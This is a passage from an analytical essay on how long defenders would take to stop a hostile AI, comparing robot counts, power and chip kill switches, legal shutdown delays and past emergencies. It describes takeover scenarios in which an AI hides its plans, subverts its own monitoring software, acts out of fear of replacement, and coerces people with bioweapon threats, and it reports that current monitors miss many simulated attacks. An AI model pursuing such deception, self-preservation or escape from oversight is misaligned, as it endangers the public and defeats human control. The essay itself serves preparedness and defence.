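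An AI with 5 million robots would need only one doubling, and with 10 million it would need none. Nobody has that many capable robots today, but Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by about the end of 2030. A walkout would do little harm to an AI with millions of robots. The defenders would have to disable the robots, and each time they halved the number, the AI would need another year. If they disabled three-quarters of a force of 5 million in the first month, the AI would have 1.25 million left and would need three years instead of one.

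How quickly defenders could stop the robots depends on decisions made before the robots leave the factory. Gruetzemacher suggests requiring robots to get regular authorization codes from infrastructure that people control, and building the check into hardware so that software cannot override it. If a robot needed a new code every week, defenders could stop it within a week by withholding the next code, provided that the AI couldn't obtain or forge one.

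An AI with its own territory could keep human workers instead of replacing them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes several ways an AI could get territory in his 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. People it had bribed, threatened or persuaded could rent land and servers in their own names. The AI could also make a deal with a government. Once the territory had enough weapons and human allies, other countries might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small states.

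Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, explained in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, why a government might agree to this. Countries that had fallen behind in AI might trade workers and land for technology, especially if they feared a rival would otherwise take the offer. When Patel doubted that any government would be so foolish, Shulman pointed to the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Most of the fighters who overthrew the Aztec empire were local people who expected to benefit, but the Spanish gradually subjugated them too.

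If the AI reduced its needs to a million workers and kept 800,000 people and 200,000 robots, it would have nobody to replace. It would still have difficulty getting supplies, because such a small economy could hardly make its own advanced chips. Embargoes can work within months. American rubber imports fell by 96 percent in three quarters after Japan's conquests. But buyers can also get around embargoes, as Ukrainian companies did when they bought parts through intermediaries despite China's limits on drone exports.

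If some goods got past the embargo, the two sides might build weapons against each other for years. The defenders would have a much larger economy, and at first they could more than double their weapons output in a year, since American munitions output more than quadrupled in 1942. But American output peaked less than two years after Pearl Harbor, when the country had few unemployed people left. An AI that could build its own workers would not be limited by a labor shortage, so the defenders would do best to act early.

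### Cutting power, supplies and maintenance

Defenders might not have to build anything to stop an AI that still depends on people. Gruetzemacher lists five things an AI needs to operate worldwide: data centers, networks, robots, production and power. Some of these might be enough to keep it running in one region, but losing any one of them would stop it from operating worldwide. Electricity is the quickest to cut. A data center would decline over months without spare parts, and might run for years without new chips.

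Shulman agrees that an AI would be exposed if it acted early, because the largest server farms are few and easy to identify. The AI would also depend on power, cooling, repairs and deliveries, and the defenders could win by interrupting any one of these for long enough. This is the main reason to expect the defenders to win whenever the AI still needs millions of people.

Cutting the power to a hostile AI may take longer than expected. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) finds that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could legally do it fast enough. If a company refused to shut down its own system, the government would realistically have to go through the courts. Officials might also struggle to locate the AI. In two recent events, data centers that had lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. According to the paper, current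 policy proposals don't solve these problems because they focus on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to stop it.

The legal obstacles would probably shrink in the situation considered here. The report says officials would most want a power shutdown against a moderately dangerous system on hardware they could identify, and in that case they would presumably follow normal procedures. But Congress declared war the day after Pearl Harbor and authorized force within a week of September 11, and it would probably act as quickly against an AI that everyone recognized as hostile. Legislation couldn't remove the physical obstacle of backup power, but generators need fuel, so defenders who controlled the roads and pipelines could wait for it to run out.

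California may shorten the authorization lag. A state report published on November 16, 2026, proposes letting officials order an immediate halt to a model when there is compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would stay in effect while courts reviewed it, although a developer could ask for a temporary injunction. The legislature would first have to create this power.

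According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the proposal would also make companies prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers and have independent experts test them regularly. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if catastrophe seemed imminent. But according to the state report, models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

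Chips that stop by default would help more. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid license. The defenders could then stop an AI by not renewing the licenses for its chips, without having to find it or cut its power. But the chips would have to resist tampering, and every country with access to advanced chips would have to cooperate. AFP's *Can we shut down AI?* (2026) reports that a co-founder of Anthropic thinks the law may need to require kill switches.

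Without such chips, defenders who want a worldwide effect have only drastic options. Michael Vermeer of RAND examines three that the United States could in theory use alone and at short notice: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI tools to fight the rogue system. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer considers a complete internet shutdown particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher thinks partial disruption would still help, though the AI would probably keep spreading.

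### An AI that waits

All these measures assume that the AI reveals itself while it still needs people. Shulman argues that a patient AI would not. In his account, AI systems first take over the computers they run on, including the software meant to monitor and correct them. People then see good test results, believe that their safety methods work, and keep building chip factories, computers and robots, partly because no country wants to fall behind its rivals. Eventually a largely automated military does not obey an order.

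The AI's replacement time would be zero by then. No response in the table would be fast enough, because the defenders would have built the AI's workforce during the waiting period. Shulman told Patel he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day.

He also gave reasons why an AI might not wait. Newer models could replace it before it had a chance to act, rival AIs might move first, and people could discover the plot at any time. Staying hidden would be hard because training pushes an AI toward the answers people rate most highly, and people would rate evidence of a conspiracy highly. Human plotters have never faced this pressure. An AI that feared replacement might therefore risk acting early, while it still depended on human workers.

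Present monitoring would not reliably catch a hostile AI. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. According to Axios, the monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. Testers had designed the attacks to be hard to detect, so the results don't show how often the monitoring would miss ordinary misbehavior. But a patient AI would also choose attacks that are hard to detect.

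Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt development of the most advanced AI, go further. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states, "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that let people shut it down. In their view, any disaster that served as a warning would come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it.

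This is convincing for an AI that is already far more capable than its opponents, since it would know when it could win. It is harder to say whether some earlier system would be able to plan a takeover but misjudge its chances. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so the middle stages might cause little visible harm. They may be right, but intelligence alone doesn't supply robots. A superintelligence that escaped its developers this year would still need people to run the power plants, and it would have to deceive them until it could replace them.

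Karnofsky argues that AI could win by numbers, even without superhuman intelligence. He assumes that training the first AI with human-level skills takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computation used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year. He compares that number of copies to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on the same hardware.

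The calculation depends on rough guesses about computing costs, but even a hundredth of his figure would be a very large organization. However, the copies could only do office work. Three hundred million of them could design robots, run companies and break into computers, but they couldn't replace an electrical transformer. They would shorten the replacement time only by getting people or machines to do physical work. They might be most useful for creating the conditions for the territory scenario, since they could negotiate with many governments and potential allies at once.

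### What the historical cases lack

A hostile AI might interfere with the response from inside by forging orders, deleting evidence or sabotaging factories, which none of the enemies in the table could do. The war in Ukraine is the closest example of a contest with an enemy that adapts. Ukrainian drone makers kept finding ways to counter Russian jamming, which shows that defenders can adapt too, at least when they can trust their own tools and communications.

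The best reply is to prepare controls that an AI cannot outsmart. Gruetzemacher proposes giving power plants physical off switches that a cyberattack cannot bypass, and requiring two people to approve a restart in person. He also thinks strong defenses could deter an AI by making its plans less certain to succeed. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses an optimistic RAND paper, which argues that practical safeguards could protect critical infrastructure even against a superintelligence. The same safeguards would help against a person who used such an AI to seize power. But a switch works only if someone is willing to use it, and an AI might persuade or frighten that person out of doing so.

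A hostile AI might also disable the responders. Shulman gives the example of biological weapons, which he says depend less on large amounts of equipment than any other weapon of mass destruction. An AI could threaten to release a deadly virus if anyone attacked its servers, or release one and offer the cure to those who surrendered. A vaccine might come too late, since Americans received their 100 millionth dose of COVID-19 vaccine 14 months after scientists published the virus's genome. A deadlier virus could also interrupt power and water, which stayed on in 2020 because most people who caught COVID-19 survived.

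An AI that still needed millions of workers would harm itself by carrying out a threat to release a pandemic, because the pandemic would kill many of them. Shulman says the threat becomes more credible once the AI has a "seed," equipment that can rebuild industry without people, which he calls an extreme technological demand. Until then, the threat might do more to delay authorization than to damage the response. Governments could make it less frightening by stocking masks and protective suits for the crews of essential plants, and they could buy these before knowing whether the danger would come from an AI or from nature.

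Finally, the defenders might depend on what they had to switch off. The United States could give up new cars in 1942 because it didn't need them to make tanks. But AI could end up running the warehouses, banks and power grids that the defenders relied on to mobilize. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt businesses worldwide and that they need to plan for it. Because a wide shutdown of power could harm billions of people, Gruetzemacher would reserve it for the moment when people were about to lose control permanently.

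Most organizations worked without AI agents until very recently, and many of the people who did the work are still there, which helps the defenders in the near term. Companies could also keep manual procedures and practice using them. This advantage shrinks every year as people forget how to do the work or never learn it. The number of robots also grows every year, so if the AI revealed itself late, its replacement time would be shorter and the defenders' production time would be longer. Switching off only the AI would be much less disruptive than switching off every computer it might have entered, which is another reason to have ways of finding it quickly.

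### Whether a warning speeds up the next response

People sometimes respond faster because of an earlier incident. SARS left East Asian governments with clear chains of command and 3M with spare mask machines. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI decided that its responders must pause suspicious activity unless they can identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. According to Axios, the company says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Nobody outside the company appears to have verified this, and it is easier to catch an incident one has already studied than a new one.

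Experience can also prepare people for the wrong threat. Before September 11, the FAA based its hijacking procedure on the assumption that hijackers would want to land. A Texas mask maker learned from the swine flu that expanding in an emergency could almost bankrupt it. During COVID-19, the Philippines waited for more cases before each new stay-at-home order, although it had more experience each time.

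Governments may lose some of their emergency powers too. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* reports that Michigan's supreme court struck down a law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them, and Kentucky and Ohio passed limits of their own. These changes may protect people from abuse, but they could lengthen the authorization lag in the next emergency.

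Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a shock would make governments act sensibly. They point out that some people suspected a laboratory leak caused COVID-19, yet by August 2025 the world had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. After September 11, the United States overthrew Iraq's government, which had little to do with the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might ask for permission to build better AI for defense.

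Yudkowsky and Soares overstate how strongly COVID-19 and September 11 support their view. Both events show that governments often act against the wrong target or fail to prevent the next disaster, but in both cases they acted very fast against the danger people could see. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that politicians who already wanted a ban on superintelligence might use a small AI disaster to get one, much as supporters of invading Iraq used September 11.

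An incident would shorten the response to a hostile AI only if it happened early enough and alarmed people who were not already worried. Those people would also have to blame AI for it and want restrictions rather than more AI for defense. Few plausible incidents meet all these conditions. For example, investigators might never learn that an AI had helped to design a virus. A series of slightly worse cyberattacks would be easier to trace, but people might get used to them. The Hugging Face breach clearly involved AI agents, but it killed nobody and interrupted no service that most people used. In response, OpenAI changed its internal procedures within weeks, while the federal response consisted mostly of inquiries and voluntary commitments.

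In a poll of Americans cited by the Cato Institute, 17 percent considered it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46 percent thought this moderately or significantly likely. These fears might shorten the time people take to recognize the threat, because a hostile AI would confirm what they already believed. But people who agree that AI is dangerous in general could still disagree about whether a particular system has to be switched off today.

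The Cato Institute wants legislators to define in advance what counts as an AI emergency, based on objective, verifiable findings, so that officials cannot declare one merely because the public is anxious. Settling the definition early could save weeks of argument, but it could also give a deceptive AI more time, because the AI would know what evidence to hide.
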